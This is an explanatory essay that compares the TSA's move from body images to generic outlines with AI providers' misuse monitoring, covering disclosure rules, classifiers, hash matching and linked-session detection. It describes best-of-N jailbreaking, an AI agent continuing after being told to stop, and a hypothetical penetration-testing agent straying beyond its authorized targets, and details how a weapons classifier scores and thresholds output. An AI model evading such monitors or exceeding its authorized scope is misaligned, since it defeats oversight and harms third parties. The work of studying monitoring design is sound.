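# Monitoring AI Systems for Misuse with Limited Exposure of User Data

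## How airport scanners went from body images to a generic outline

Airport body scanners search passengers for weapons and explosives under their clothing, including plastic explosives that a metal detector misses. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using them in 2008. For the first few years, an officer in a closed room looked at a detailed image of each passenger's body, with the face blurred. In 2011 the TSA began installing software that does the searching, so an officer at an upgraded machine sees either the word "OK" or a plain outline of a person with a box over the spot that needs a closer look.

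Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. Some people use the models for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons work, so the companies check for misuse, but the conversations they check are often private. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a monitor that would show its staff the category and severity of a suspected misuse but not the conversation. This design is close to the scanner's outline with the box. The scanner change is a good test case for such a monitor because it is finished, and the public record shows how it came about, what its critics thought of it and what it did not change.

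### What the officers saw

The TSA used two types of scanner. Millimeter-wave machines bounce radio-frequency energy off the body and build a three-dimensional image from the reflections. Backscatter machines did much the same with a weak X-ray beam, which sometimes showed the bones of the shin or forehead. The *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for TSA Advanced Imaging Technology* (2011), from the TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, devotes much of its length to precautions against misuse of the images. Privacy depended on dividing information between two officers who talked by radio. One viewed the images in a remote room and could not see the passengers, while the other stood with the passenger and could not see the image. An algorithm blurred or degraded the face, nobody could take a camera or phone into the viewing room, and the image left the screen once the officers had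 cleared the passenger.

The new software made that separation unnecessary and eliminated the job in the remote room. The monitor moved onto the scanner, in public view, where the passenger and officer could see the same picture. Blogger Bob (2011), the TSA's official blogger, explained that a passenger who set off no alarm would produce no outline. After an alarm, the officer would pat down the marked area, although DHS warned that several marks could lead to a full search.

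The TSA describes the outline as identical for all passengers. But the agency called it the same for passengers "based on gender" in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the federal rule that governs the scanners. The display seems to have still depended on the passenger's gender at that time.

### From a rejected product to a legal requirement

Amsterdam's Schiphol airport used such software before American airports did. In September 2010, Blogger Bob wrote that the software did not yet meet the TSA's screening requirements. False alarms were probably a large part of the reason. Biesecker reported in *ATR Capability For Body Imagers Still High On False Alarms* that the TSA's head of security technology considered the rate at Schiphol unacceptable for US use. The agency had its own reason to keep trying, since the software would let it run each machine with one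 fewer officer.

Laboratory tests began that fall. The first airport trial started in Las Vegas on February 1, 2011, with Atlanta and Washington's Reagan National to follow. On July 20 the TSA announced that it would upgrade the millimeter-wave machines nationwide over "the next few months" (TSA, 2011). The agency then had nearly 500 scanners in service, counting both millimeter-wave and X-ray machines. For the X-ray machines, it promised only to test similar software in the fall.

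In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012, the U.S. Congress required every scanner used on passengers to have the generic-outline software starting June 1, 2012. The TSA could extend the deadline by up to a year at a time, but only if the software made screening substantially less effective or needed more testing. The agency extended the deadline to June 1, 2013.

Rapiscan, which made the X-ray machines, still could not supply software that worked on them. On January 18, 2013, the TSA announced in *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* that it had ended the contract and that Rapiscan would remove the machines at its own expense. There were 174 of them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners*. ProPublica's *TSA Removes X-Ray Body Scanners From Airports* reported that the TSA had already removed the machines from several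 of the busiest airports because an officer had to look at every image, which slowed the lines. By May 16, 2013, the TSA had taken the last machine without the software out of service.

Public pressure and the TSA's interest in saving staff were enough to change the machines for which a fix existed. The TSA dealt with the rest only after a statute set a deadline, and it had to give up working equipment to comply.

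### Captured, processed, seen and stored

The TSA said in its July 2011 announcement that the new display "eliminates privacy concerns." Whether that was right depends on what concerns a passenger: what the sensor captures, what the software processes, what a person sees, or what the machine stores.

The TSA installed software on scanners already in airports, and the scanners still captured data by bouncing waves off the whole body. The 2012 law even defines a body scanner as a device that creates a visual image showing the surface of the skin.

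The new software increased the amount of automated processing. Under the old arrangement, the computer formed an image and blurred the face, and a remote officer searched the image. *Fixing the Body Scanner* (Kapeller, 2014), a master's thesis on the American debate over the software, describes the change as a transfer of the detection job from the officer to the machine. The TSA believed that the machine did this job about as well as an officer and probably faster. Covert tests exist to check that belief. By 2016 the agency was also stating that its current scanners could no longer create an image of the passenger. They produced an "internal code of the passenger," which the software analyzed to decide where to draw the box. This is a real change from an image on a screen, but code that lets software locate an object on someone's body presumably still contains a good deal of information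 about the body.

What a person sees is the part that changed beyond recognition. An officer who used to examine a body now looks at a diagram.

The switch to a generic outline hardly changed storage, because the TSA's policy was already to store nothing. The agency had manufacturers disable the storage functions on early scanners, and by January 2011 the software that DHS described for airport use had none. This policy protected passengers before the outline existed and did not depend on it.

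A passenger who looks at the public monitor can verify what the officer beside it sees, but not what the machine captured or whether a copy exists somewhere. On February 2, 2011, one day after the Las Vegas trial began, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued the TSA for documents on whether scanners with the new software still kept or transferred the underlying raw images. In its 2016 rule, the TSA said that the scanners could not store, transmit or print images and that officers could not turn on such a function. That may well be true, but passengers cannot confirm it by looking at the outline.

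The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the change and disputed the claim that it settled the matter. Stanley (2011), in *TSA Scanners Start Moving From Naked Bodies to Stick-Figure Outlines*, called the software "a significant improvement for privacy," credited the hundreds of thousands of people who had complained, and thought the TSA should have started with it. Stanley's reservations mostly fall outside the display:

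- The scan was still an intrusive search under people's clothing.
- The machines' design allowed them to store images, and it was unclear whether operators could still get at the raw ones.
- The X-ray machines, about half of those in service, were not getting the software.
- People with prosthetic breasts, colostomy appliances, catheter tubes or adult diapers would still set off alarms that an officer had to investigate.
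- The TSA's pat-downs stayed as invasive as before, and there would be more of them if the software raised more alarms than officers had.

The withdrawal of the X-ray machines resolved the complaint about coverage. The 2016 rule resolved the one about raw images, at least for those who trust the agency's word. The last two objections remain the strongest because they concern what happens after the alarm, which a more discreet screen doesn't change. The new arrangement could even be worse in one respect for a passenger with a prosthesis. The box over the chest now appears on a monitor in public view, where the officer and possibly other travelers can see it. Previously, a stranger in another room would have seen the image and known nothing else about the person.

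### What an AI provider can see

When someone types a question to ChatGPT or Claude, the text goes to computers that the provider owns or rents. The provider is the company that runs the model and is responsible for monitoring it. The model processes the text on those computers, so the provider receives everything the user sends. Airport passengers can generally decline the scanner and take a pat-down instead, but users can't get an answer without sending their question.

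The product and the contract determine what happens afterwards to the user's prompts and the model's answers. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets one program call another. For these customers, OpenAI by default keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. The logs may include prompts, answers and the output of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud." Some approved customers instead have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them.

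Anthropic, which makes Claude, retains conversations on its consumer plans. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since June 9, 2026 it has also required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including for organizations that previously had zero data retention. It has since made some of those organizations eligible to use one of these models, Fable, without retention. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations, but that a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged something. So a provider that holds a conversation can read it, and whether anyone does depends on the provider's own rules.

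Misuse monitoring means checking whether people are using an AI system in ways that its rules or the law forbid. A model can refuse a single harmful request without monitoring, but monitoring deals with requests that get through and with users who reword a refused request and try again. Software examines the content and flags possible misuse, and the provider then decides whether to look closer or act against the account.

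OpenAI's new design, Private Safety Processing, changes what the company's staff receive after a flag. OpenAI previewed it in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and its API documentation now includes it as an option. The four layers correspond to the scanner as follows.

| | Scanner with the new software | OpenAI's API by default | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
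| Captured | Energy reflected from the whole body | Every prompt and answer | Every prompt and answer |
| Processed | Software searches for objects | Classifiers label the content | Software looks for patterns across related interactions |
| Seen by the overseer's staff | "OK," or a box on an outline | Potentially the content itself | Category and severity of the alert |
| Stored | Nothing once the passenger is clear | Content and labels, for up to 30 days | Content, on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that the customer holds |

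As at the airport, privacy improves because software examines the data instead of people. Private Safety Processing involves more automated analysis than plain zero data retention, under which OpenAI's safety systems evaluate each interaction separately. A customer who worries about OpenAI's employees reading its business plans has good reason to prefer it, but one who objects to any analysis by OpenAI's software gains little. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law, and people review them.

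The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives the short version. The public monitor at airports similarly lets passengers see what the officer sees, but here the monitored party sees more than the overseer. However, the customer is usually a company, so the employee or end user whose conversation raised the alert may never hear of it.

### Where the comparison fails

A millimeter-wave scan takes about a second and a half and checks whether a passenger is carrying an object. But misuse of an AI model often depends on intent, and one message may not contain enough information to judge that. A question about a software flaw could come from the engineer who has to repair it or from someone who plans to use it to break in.

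Evidence of misuse tends to build up over many messages. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Any one of them might look like an oddly worded question. Anthropic says classifiers can also detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns only when they can compare many requests. OpenAI adds users who coordinate across several accounts and users who disguise a threat as routine research. It also wants to catch AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when they keep going after someone has told them to stop, even though the user may have no ill intent.

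An airport scanner can discard each scan before the next passenger because earlier scans don't help with later ones. A monitor can't do this if it has to recognize the three-hundredth variation of a prompt, because it needs some record of the earlier ones. It needs a retention window, a period during which content stays available for comparison. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) mainly contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Both designs keep the content somewhere, but they differ in who holds it and who has the key.

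The comparison also fails at secondary inspection, the closer look that follows a flag. At the checkpoint this is a pat-down, which can be unpleasant but gathers new evidence from a person who is present, usually settles the question on the spot, and doesn't require anyone to view an image of the body. Inspecting a flagged conversation more closely means reading it, which the flag was supposed to make unnecessary. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. They can ask the customer to share it, restrict the account based on the flag's category and severity, or leave the investigation to the customer, who in some cases will be the party under suspicion.

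## Deciding what each overseer needs to see

A disclosure rule states in writing who sees which facts, for what purpose and under what conditions. Anyone building a misuse monitor should write one before choosing the technology. Otherwise staff will probably see whatever the system produces, and someone will have to hide the private details later.

This is roughly what happened with body scanners. Around 2000, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote software that searched scans for plastic and ceramic objects, which look grainy where skin looks smooth. It could mark what it found on a generic human figure, and it found objects about as well as trained people looking at the same images. L-3 Communications, a scanner manufacturer, later acquired the research and told Ontario's privacy commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, that it had no plans to build the software into its machines.

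Cavoukian argued for such filters in the Ontario Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Whole Body Imaging in Airport Scanners* (2009). She said that an outline shows hidden objects as clearly as a detailed image of the body, so airports lose no security by using the outline. She wanted governments to make sure that the machines had strong filters and that staff switched them on. She also wanted a complete ban on storing or transmitting images. Her argument depends on the outline showing everything that matters. The TSA's later complaints about false alarms suggest that automatic detection, at least, was harder in an airport than in a laboratory.

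Her paper also describes a trial at Kelowna airport in Canada, which divided the work between two officers as the TSA did. The officer beside the passenger saw only a generic outline marked with the areas to check, and the TSA had a similar display. So the outline already existed before 2011 for the officer who only had to know where to pat someone down. The other officer needed the image because a person still had to find the object. Anyone writing a disclosure rule has to work out in the same way what each overseer must decide.

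### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues generalize this approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. In a secret ballot, for example, the public should learn the true count, but nobody should learn how anyone else voted. Once the designers have settled on that, they can look for technology that achieves it, such as a curtained booth and a ballot box.

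The method doesn't determine which standards to set. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and point out that a company could use perfect encryption to work out how to manipulate its users. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) is more useful for setting standards. It contains a checklist for US government programs that use personal data, and much of it applies to an AI provider. The program needs a clearly stated purpose, because otherwise nobody can judge whether it works. Its operators should show that they need personal data at all, use no more than necessary, and keep a tamper-resistant record of who opened which data. They should get approval from someone outside the program for the most sensitive uses.

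Trask and colleagues divide the technical work into five parts. One is input privacy, which means that someone can process information without being able to see it, as the post office does when it delivers a sealed letter. The new scanner software provides this, but the old arrangement couldn't because an officer had to look at the information to process it.

Output privacy means that the recipient can't work backwards from the result to the rest of the data. If two passengers have nothing under their clothes, an airport body scanner shows "OK" for both, which reveals nothing about either body. The protection is weaker for a passenger with a colostomy appliance, because the scanner shows a box at the waist and the operator can make a fairly good guess about what is there.

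Input verification means the recipient can check where the information came from. This is easy at the scanner, where the officer can see who is standing in it. It's harder for an AI provider, because the account it is looking at may be stolen.

Output verification means someone can check that the processing was done correctly. An "OK" from a body scanner is of little use if the software didn't really search, and a tester can check whether it did by walking through with a hidden object.

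Flow governance is about who can change the arrangement and whether the people with a stake in it can rely on it staying as agreed. The 2012 law provides some of that assurance because it prevents the TSA from quietly going back to body images.

Privacy and verification often conflict. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driver's license, which shows a bartender the customer's name and address when only the customer's age is relevant. The customer could cut out the birth date and show only that, but no bartender would accept it. They call this the bundling problem. Similarly, a provider's staff who receive a flag without the conversation lack the context they would need to trust it.

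Some systems don't need all five parts. In the paper's example of electricity meters, nobody has a reason to falsify the readings, so verification hardly matters. A misuse monitor probably needs all five, because its users may want to deceive it and its operator may want to exaggerate how private it is.

### Overseers can misuse information too

An auditor who reads conversations to check that a provider's staff aren't reading them becomes one more person who has seen them. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Each overseer is a new party, often better informed, who could misuse the information. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues add that whoever holds a record can alter it before passing it on. This matters a good deal when the holder is a customer suspected of misuse.

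An auditor can run agreed tests on data that stays hidden, and receive only the results and proof that the tests ran correctly. Bluemke and colleagues suggest something similar for AI models in therapy apps, where the model's owner would check the quality of the answers without learning anything about a particular user. These methods reduce what the overseer learns, but someone still has to choose the tests and write the software.

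Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency," describes several further limits in *Security without Dystopia*:

- A query budget limits how many questions an overseer can ask. An investigator with 20 lookups a month can follow up cases but can't trawl through every customer.
- Query filters allow some kinds of questions and block others.
- Time windows keep recent records open and seal older ones. They can also work the other way, so that sensitive records open only after a delay.
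- Multi-party keys open a record only if several parties agree, and overseers can withdraw permissions that someone has abused.

Drexler combines these in a sketch of a system for detecting planned bombings, hijackings and bioterrorism. AI software examines a lot of data inside a sealed environment and reports only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Substantial evidence lets them ask more, much as a subpoena would. An AI provider could copy most of this, though it would have to decide for itself how much evidence is substantial. Limiting the number of questions mainly prevents mass surveillance, and would not stop an employee who needs only one query to read an ex-partner's conversations.

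### Example: a security firm's agent

Suppose companies hire a security firm to test their defenses by trying to break in. The firm's AI agent scans a client's network, tries leaked passwords and gets into the payroll server through an unpatched flaw. The contract allows all of this, but it looks like a real attack to the AI provider's monitor.

The transcript contains the client's name, the passwords that worked and a list of flaws that anyone could still exploit. The client may have no relationship with the AI provider. The client agreed to let the security firm see its weaknesses and would have good reason to object if the provider's staff saw them too.

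Reading the transcript wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either, because an intruder's agent could produce much the same commands and also claim to have permission. The provider would learn more by checking whether the client authorized tests on that server. The client could digitally sign a list of the machines that the firm may attack, software could compare the agent's targets with the list, and the provider's staff would see only "on the list" or "not on the list." The provider would have to know that the signature belongs to the network's real owner, since an intruder could also sign a list.

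The disclosure rule for this case might look like this:

| Overseer | What they have to decide | What they receive | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking system (software) | Whether to stop the agent's next action | All of the traffic, plus the signed list | It can see everything but may pass on only a flag, and it deletes the content when the retention window ends |
| Provider's enforcement team | Whether to restrict the account | Category, severity, whether the target is on the list, and the number of earlier flags | The client's name, passwords and flaws, unless the target is off the list and the customer's explanation doesn't settle the matter |
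| Customer's security staff | Whether the agent or an employee broke the contract | The alert and the full transcript | Other customers' data |
| Auditor | Whether the monitor and the staff follow the rule | Counts of flags and outcomes, the record of who opened what, and results of planted tests | Customer content, unless someone complains about a particular case and the customer agrees |
| Police | Whether to investigate a crime | Nothing by default | Specific records of one account, which open only after a valid legal demand or in an emergency that the rule defines |

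Usually, the payroll server is on the list, so the agent continues. The customer's security staff can look at the alert, and nobody at the provider reads anything.

Now suppose the agent finds a saved password on the payroll server and uses it to enter a supplier's network, which isn't on the list. The blocking system stops it. The enforcement team sees a flag for a severe intrusion against a target off the list, and asks the customer for an explanation. The customer's staff read the transcript, find that the agent went outside the contract, and warn the supplier. This process works as long as the customer is honest. The alert should go to someone who doesn't run the agent, and the provider should have a way to tell whether anyone has changed the transcript.

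A new customer with no list is a harder case, because the enforcement team has a severe flag and no innocent explanation for it. The team can restrict the account without reading anything, which protects the clients' secrets, but a small honest firm that hasn't done the paperwork then loses access. Some firms in that position would rather show the provider a few lines of the transcript, and the rule should let them.

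### Ranking disclosures from a count to a transcript

The security firm's case could reach a person in five forms, from least to most revealing:

1. A count: three customers triggered intrusion flags this week.
2. A category and severity: network intrusion, high.
3. A summary: an agent used a leaked password and an unrepaired flaw to enter a payroll server.
4. A redacted excerpt: the agent's actual commands, without names, addresses and passwords.
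5. The full transcript.

Some current products show the provider's staff only the category and severity of a flag. Adding a summary or an excerpt reveals more user data but makes it easier to check whether the flag was right. The difference between the two is especially important because a summary is a program's interpretation. If the program mistook a test for a burglary, its summary will probably describe a burglary. Even a short excerpt gives a person some evidence for judging whether the program was right.

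The order is only a rough guide. A summary of six months of someone's conversations can reveal far more than two lines quoted from one of them. A count identifies the user if the customer has only one employee. A category becomes much more sensitive with a name attached, since "suspected fraud, high" next to a person's name is an accusation. So the rule should specify separately whether the overseer learns who the user is.

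Redaction also protects less than people expect. Trask and colleagues note that others can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining it with other information. Reading redacted data may invade a person's privacy even if nobody could ever learn whose it is. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, held in a 2004 case that this was true of patients' medical records. In TeachPrivacy's *Government Surveillance Richard Posner*, the law professor Daniel Solove contrasts the ruling with the very different view Posner took of computers a year later.

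### Searches that reveal only wrongdoing

Showing an overseer only a category and severity seems harmless to anyone who has done nothing wrong. US courts have developed this idea furthest in Fourth Amendment cases about drug-sniffing dogs. The amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, so these cases don't directly govern a private company's monitor, but the reasoning is the same.

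In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took a traveler's suitcases and held them for 90 minutes before a dog sniffed them. The U.S. Supreme Court excluded the evidence because of the delay. But it said the sniff was not a search, because nobody had to open the suitcases and the dog revealed only whether they contained narcotics.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended this to a driver whom the police had no reason to suspect of a drug crime. Troopers stopped Roy Caballes for driving six miles an hour over the limit, and while one of them wrote a warning, another walked a dog around the car. It reacted at the trunk, where they found marijuana. The majority's argument has three premises:

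1. The Fourth Amendment protects only legitimate interests in privacy.
2. Nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband.
3. A sniff by a well-trained dog reveals only whether contraband is present.

If all three are true, the sniff harms no legitimate privacy interest, and the police need no suspicion to carry it out. The majority contrasted the dog with a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house to look for lamps used to grow marijuana. The camera could also have revealed private activities, such as when someone inside took her daily sauna.

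The third premise mostly fails for an AI monitor. A request to break into a server can be a crime or routine work, whereas the marijuana in Caballes's trunk was illegal whatever he meant to do with it. A flag on the security firm reveals something about a lawful job, as the thermal camera would have revealed the sauna. The argument works best for material that is illegal for almost anyone to have, such as known images of child sexual abuse.

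#### Dogs make mistakes

Justice David Souter, one of two dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court in *Caballes*, disputed the third premise even for drugs. "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction," he wrote. He cited a dog with 71% accuracy, another that courts had accepted as reliable though it gave false positives 7% to 38% of the time, and a study in which dogs gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time, depending on how long they had to search. When a dog alerts falsely, the police open the trunk and may find the owner's private papers. Souter therefore wanted to treat the sniff as the first step of a search.

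Later field figures support him. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* describes a Chicago Tribune investigation of suburban traffic stops from 2007 to 2009, in which police found drugs or drug equipment in only 44% of the vehicles where a dog had reacted. The dogs' defenders said some of the other vehicles may have carried drugs earlier, but admitted this didn't explain all of the failures.

Dorf (2005), in *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs*, considers Souter's objection that drug dogs make mistakes logically irrelevant. If a quarter of a dog's alerts are wrong, an officer learns from an alert that there is a 75% chance of drugs, but learns nothing about the driver's papers, which come to light only in the later search. Dorf is probably right about the legal question of whether the sniff alone is a search. But the designer of a monitor decides both what the flag contains and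 what happens after it. If a person reads every flagged conversation, wrongly flagged users lose their privacy, however little the flag itself reveals, though they may lose their accounts instead if nobody reads anything.

#### Cheap searches spread to everyone

Souter also worried that if a sniff isn't a search, the police can use it on anyone. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the other dissenter, imagined officers leading dogs around the cars at a long red light. This doesn't happen very often, because each dog needs a handler and can sniff only one car at a time.

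A misuse monitor has no such limit and normally examines every request it covers without users noticing. This lack of notice is a disadvantage compared with the dog, which Ginsburg called an intimidating animal, because a driver at least knows about the sniff and can complain.

Airports also scan passengers without any suspicion, and most passengers accept this because a bomb could kill everyone on the plane. Souter and Ginsburg both allowed that sniffs for explosives might be treated differently from sniffs for drugs. Souter wrote that a sniff that is unreasonable for marijuana may be reasonable for explosives, since reasonableness depends partly on the risk. For an AI monitor, this is a reason to keep the list of categories short and to justify each one by the harm it could prevent. Ginsburg noted that trainers usually prepare a dog for one purpose, such as detecting drugs, explosives or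 prohibited fruit. A provider, by contrast, may be able to add a category to a classifier by editing a paragraph of instructions, and each added category means searching all of its users for something new.

### Whether reading by a machine is an intrusion

Some people think privacy is at stake only when a person looks at the data. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) defended large-scale electronic surveillance by US intelligence agencies, arguing that processing by machines "cannot, as such, invade privacy." A computer isn't sentient, he argued, and its sifting protects people by keeping most of their data away from intelligence officers.

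The second half of this is a good argument for automated over human monitoring, if there has to be monitoring, but the first half is weaker. *Computers vs. Humans* (Stanley, 2012) quotes Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote of an airline screening system that "the computer has no idea what those zeros and ones represent." That fairly described software that matched names against records, but it's much less convincing for a language model that can distinguish a joke about a bomb from a plan to build one. Better software should flag fewer jokes, but it does so by extracting more information from the conversation.

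In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to a Google executive who had compared a computer reading someone's email to a dog seeing them naked. A dog can't repeat what it saw, even under a court order, but a computer may keep a copy that hackers can steal, the company can put to other uses and the government can demand. Users can't confirm that it doesn't keep one. Schneier considers it surveillance if people could look at the data, whether or not they do. Solove makes a similar reply to Posner, asking what would happen to free speech and to the government's power if the government were allowed to record everything as long as only computers processed it.

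Schneier also concedes that a computer as isolated as a dog would give us no reason to worry. This makes his objection partly an engineering problem. A provider could answer much of it by deleting content quickly and making sure its staff can't open what remains, provided that users can verify this.

Stanley's objection is harder to address through engineering. In a follow-up post for the ACLU, he argues that people dislike monitoring because they don't want to live in fear that anything they say could have bad consequences for them. Those consequences used to come mainly from people, but they can also come from a computer. A monitor that suspends accounts would still make users careful about what they type, even if it were perfectly isolated and no human read their messages.

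The disclosure rule should therefore cover both what the software may disclose and what it may do on its own. In the security firm's case, it could pause one action until the customer's staff have reviewed it, a delay of perhaps an hour. Closing the account would stop the firm's work for all of its clients, and the enforcement team could explain the closure only by giving a category and a severity.

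## Detecting misuse without a person reading the conversations

The security firm's disclosure rule depended on software being able to spot an intrusion without a person's help. Software can look for misuse in a single request, across linked sessions, or across a whole population of users, and each approach needs a very different amount of data.

| Scale | What the machine needs | What it emits |
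|---|---|---|
| Single request | The question and answer, or an image, during processing | A score, a category or "match" |
| Linked sessions | A record of earlier sessions, and a way to tell which accounts belong together | An alert about an account or group of accounts |
| Whole population | A large sample of stored conversations | Descriptions of topics, with the number of conversations in each |

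### Single requests

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists some of the automated tools the company uses to find threats and other violations, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as particular words or web addresses.

#### Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" describing what to allow and forbid, and used language models to turn it into training examples. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely.

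Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor. Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude why nerve agents stop people from breathing. The request goes through these steps:

1. Claude starts to write an answer. For each word or part of a word, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far.
2. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results. A high total suggests weapons work.
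3. The system averages the totals over recent words, so that one alarming word doesn't stop the answer.
4. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the question and answer together. This is a small Claude model that Anthropic trained for the job.
5. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier. If the result is too high, it stops the answer.

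Suppose the probe scores the student's exchange 1 and the second classifier scores it −3, where positive numbers suggest harm. The combined score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.8, which is below a threshold of zero, so the student gets an answer. Such disagreements are probably fairly common, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone. The second classifier reads the question as well as the answer because some answers look harmless without the question.

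Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have blocked 0.05% of all traffic. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as having a small Claude model check everything. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to defeat it. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's weapons questions.

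The method is also good for privacy, although Anthropic chose it mainly for cost and robustness. The probe uses numbers that Claude computes anyway, and it carries only a running average from one word to the next. The provider doesn't need to keep the text afterwards. It could store only a label such as "chemical weapons, high", or stop the answer and store nothing.

The main drawback is that the classifier detects only what Anthropic trained it to detect. A weapons classifier, for example, would need new examples and more training to detect fraud.

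#### Models that apply a written policy

A more flexible approach is to give a general language model a written policy and ask it whether a conversation breaks the policy. A reasoning model works through the question step by step before answering, which should help with borderline cases. Unlike the probe, though, it needs far too much computation to run on every word of every answer.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple policy of this kind that Anthropic has used. Claude rates how concerning a conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favorite films gets a 1, a heated but civil argument about politics gets a 2, and an explicit threat of violence gets a 5. The researchers compared Claude's ratings of 200 conversations with their own and found a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order.

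The results depend heavily on how the policy is worded. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. In a hypothetical example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude toward running, and it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is stationary. Anthropic recommends an explicit option for "nothing notable." A misuse policy needs this option even more, because a wrong answer can start an investigation.

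The model can return a number, a category or a short explanation. An explanation makes bad judgments easier to spot, but it also reveals more about the conversation to the reader.

#### Fingerprints of known images

Some images of child sexual abuse circulate for years after investigators first identify them. A provider can check for these images without keeping copies. Software computes a short string of digits, called a hash, from each known image. Organizations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children share lists of these hashes with companies. When a user uploads an image, the provider's software computes its hash and compares it with the list.

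The simplest fingerprints match only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints record coarse features, such as the pattern of light and dark areas, so an image's fingerprint barely changes when a website resizes or compresses it. If a fingerprint has 64 binary digits, the fingerprints of two unrelated images will typically differ in about half of them, while those of two versions of the same image may differ in only a few. The software reports a match when few enough digits differ.

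Of the methods here, this one comes closest to the Supreme Court's idea of a drug dog that reveals only contraband. The machine has access to the image for a moment, and for nearly all users it outputs "no match," which reveals almost nothing about the picture. Different images can occasionally have similar fingerprints, so it makes sense for a person to check the matches. The method also can't find an image that nobody has catalogued. To find those, a provider needs a classifier that assesses what the image shows.

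### Linked sessions

Requests that each look like research can together amount to an attack. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security products would detect it. A student or an engineer could ask any of these questions, but together they might suggest a cyberattack.

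Suppose attackers ask each of the three questions ten times as often as other users do. Seeing one question multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 10, which still leaves them low if attackers are rare. If the questions were independent, seeing all three would multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The real figure is lower because innocent people who ask one of the questions are also more likely to ask the others. Someone whose job is testing a company's defenses, for example, will probably ask all three. But a monitor that keeps no record of earlier questions can use only the factor of 10 from the current one.

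OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention have this limit. The same problem arises with violence. OpenAI says in its statement on community safety that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something more worrying.

To detect such patterns, the monitor has to link related requests and keep records of them for a set period. An account name is enough to link them when one person uses one account. When related requests come from several accounts, the software has to look for other connections, such as shared payment details or unusually similar prompts.

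Linking accounts creates its own privacy risks. It can connect someone's work account to a personal one they had good reason to keep separate. It can also bring suspicion on a person who merely shares an office network with the offender.

The larger drawback is that better detection requires storing more data. If a user sends 20 messages a day, a provider that retains nothing holds only the message it is processing, while a provider with a 30-day window may hold 600. A thief who breaks in, or an employee who abuses their access, could then read a month of the user's messages instead of one. A longer window would catch slower attacks, but it would also expose more messages from every user.

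The monitor could store dated labels, such as "asked about remote access", instead of text. This would expose much less and is reasonable for well-understood misuse, but it is a poor way to discover new kinds because the labels cover only what the provider thought to look for at the time. If its staff learn of a new type of attack three weeks later, they can search old text for it, but old labels will probably be useless.

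Anthropic decided that monitoring its most capable models for misuse requires storing the text of conversations. According to The Next Web, the company wrote in a risk report that its 30-day rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention." It expected the rule to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. Its willingness to take that risk is decent evidence that Anthropic believes the stored text helps, but it doesn't show how many attacks the text helps catch.

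### Whole populations

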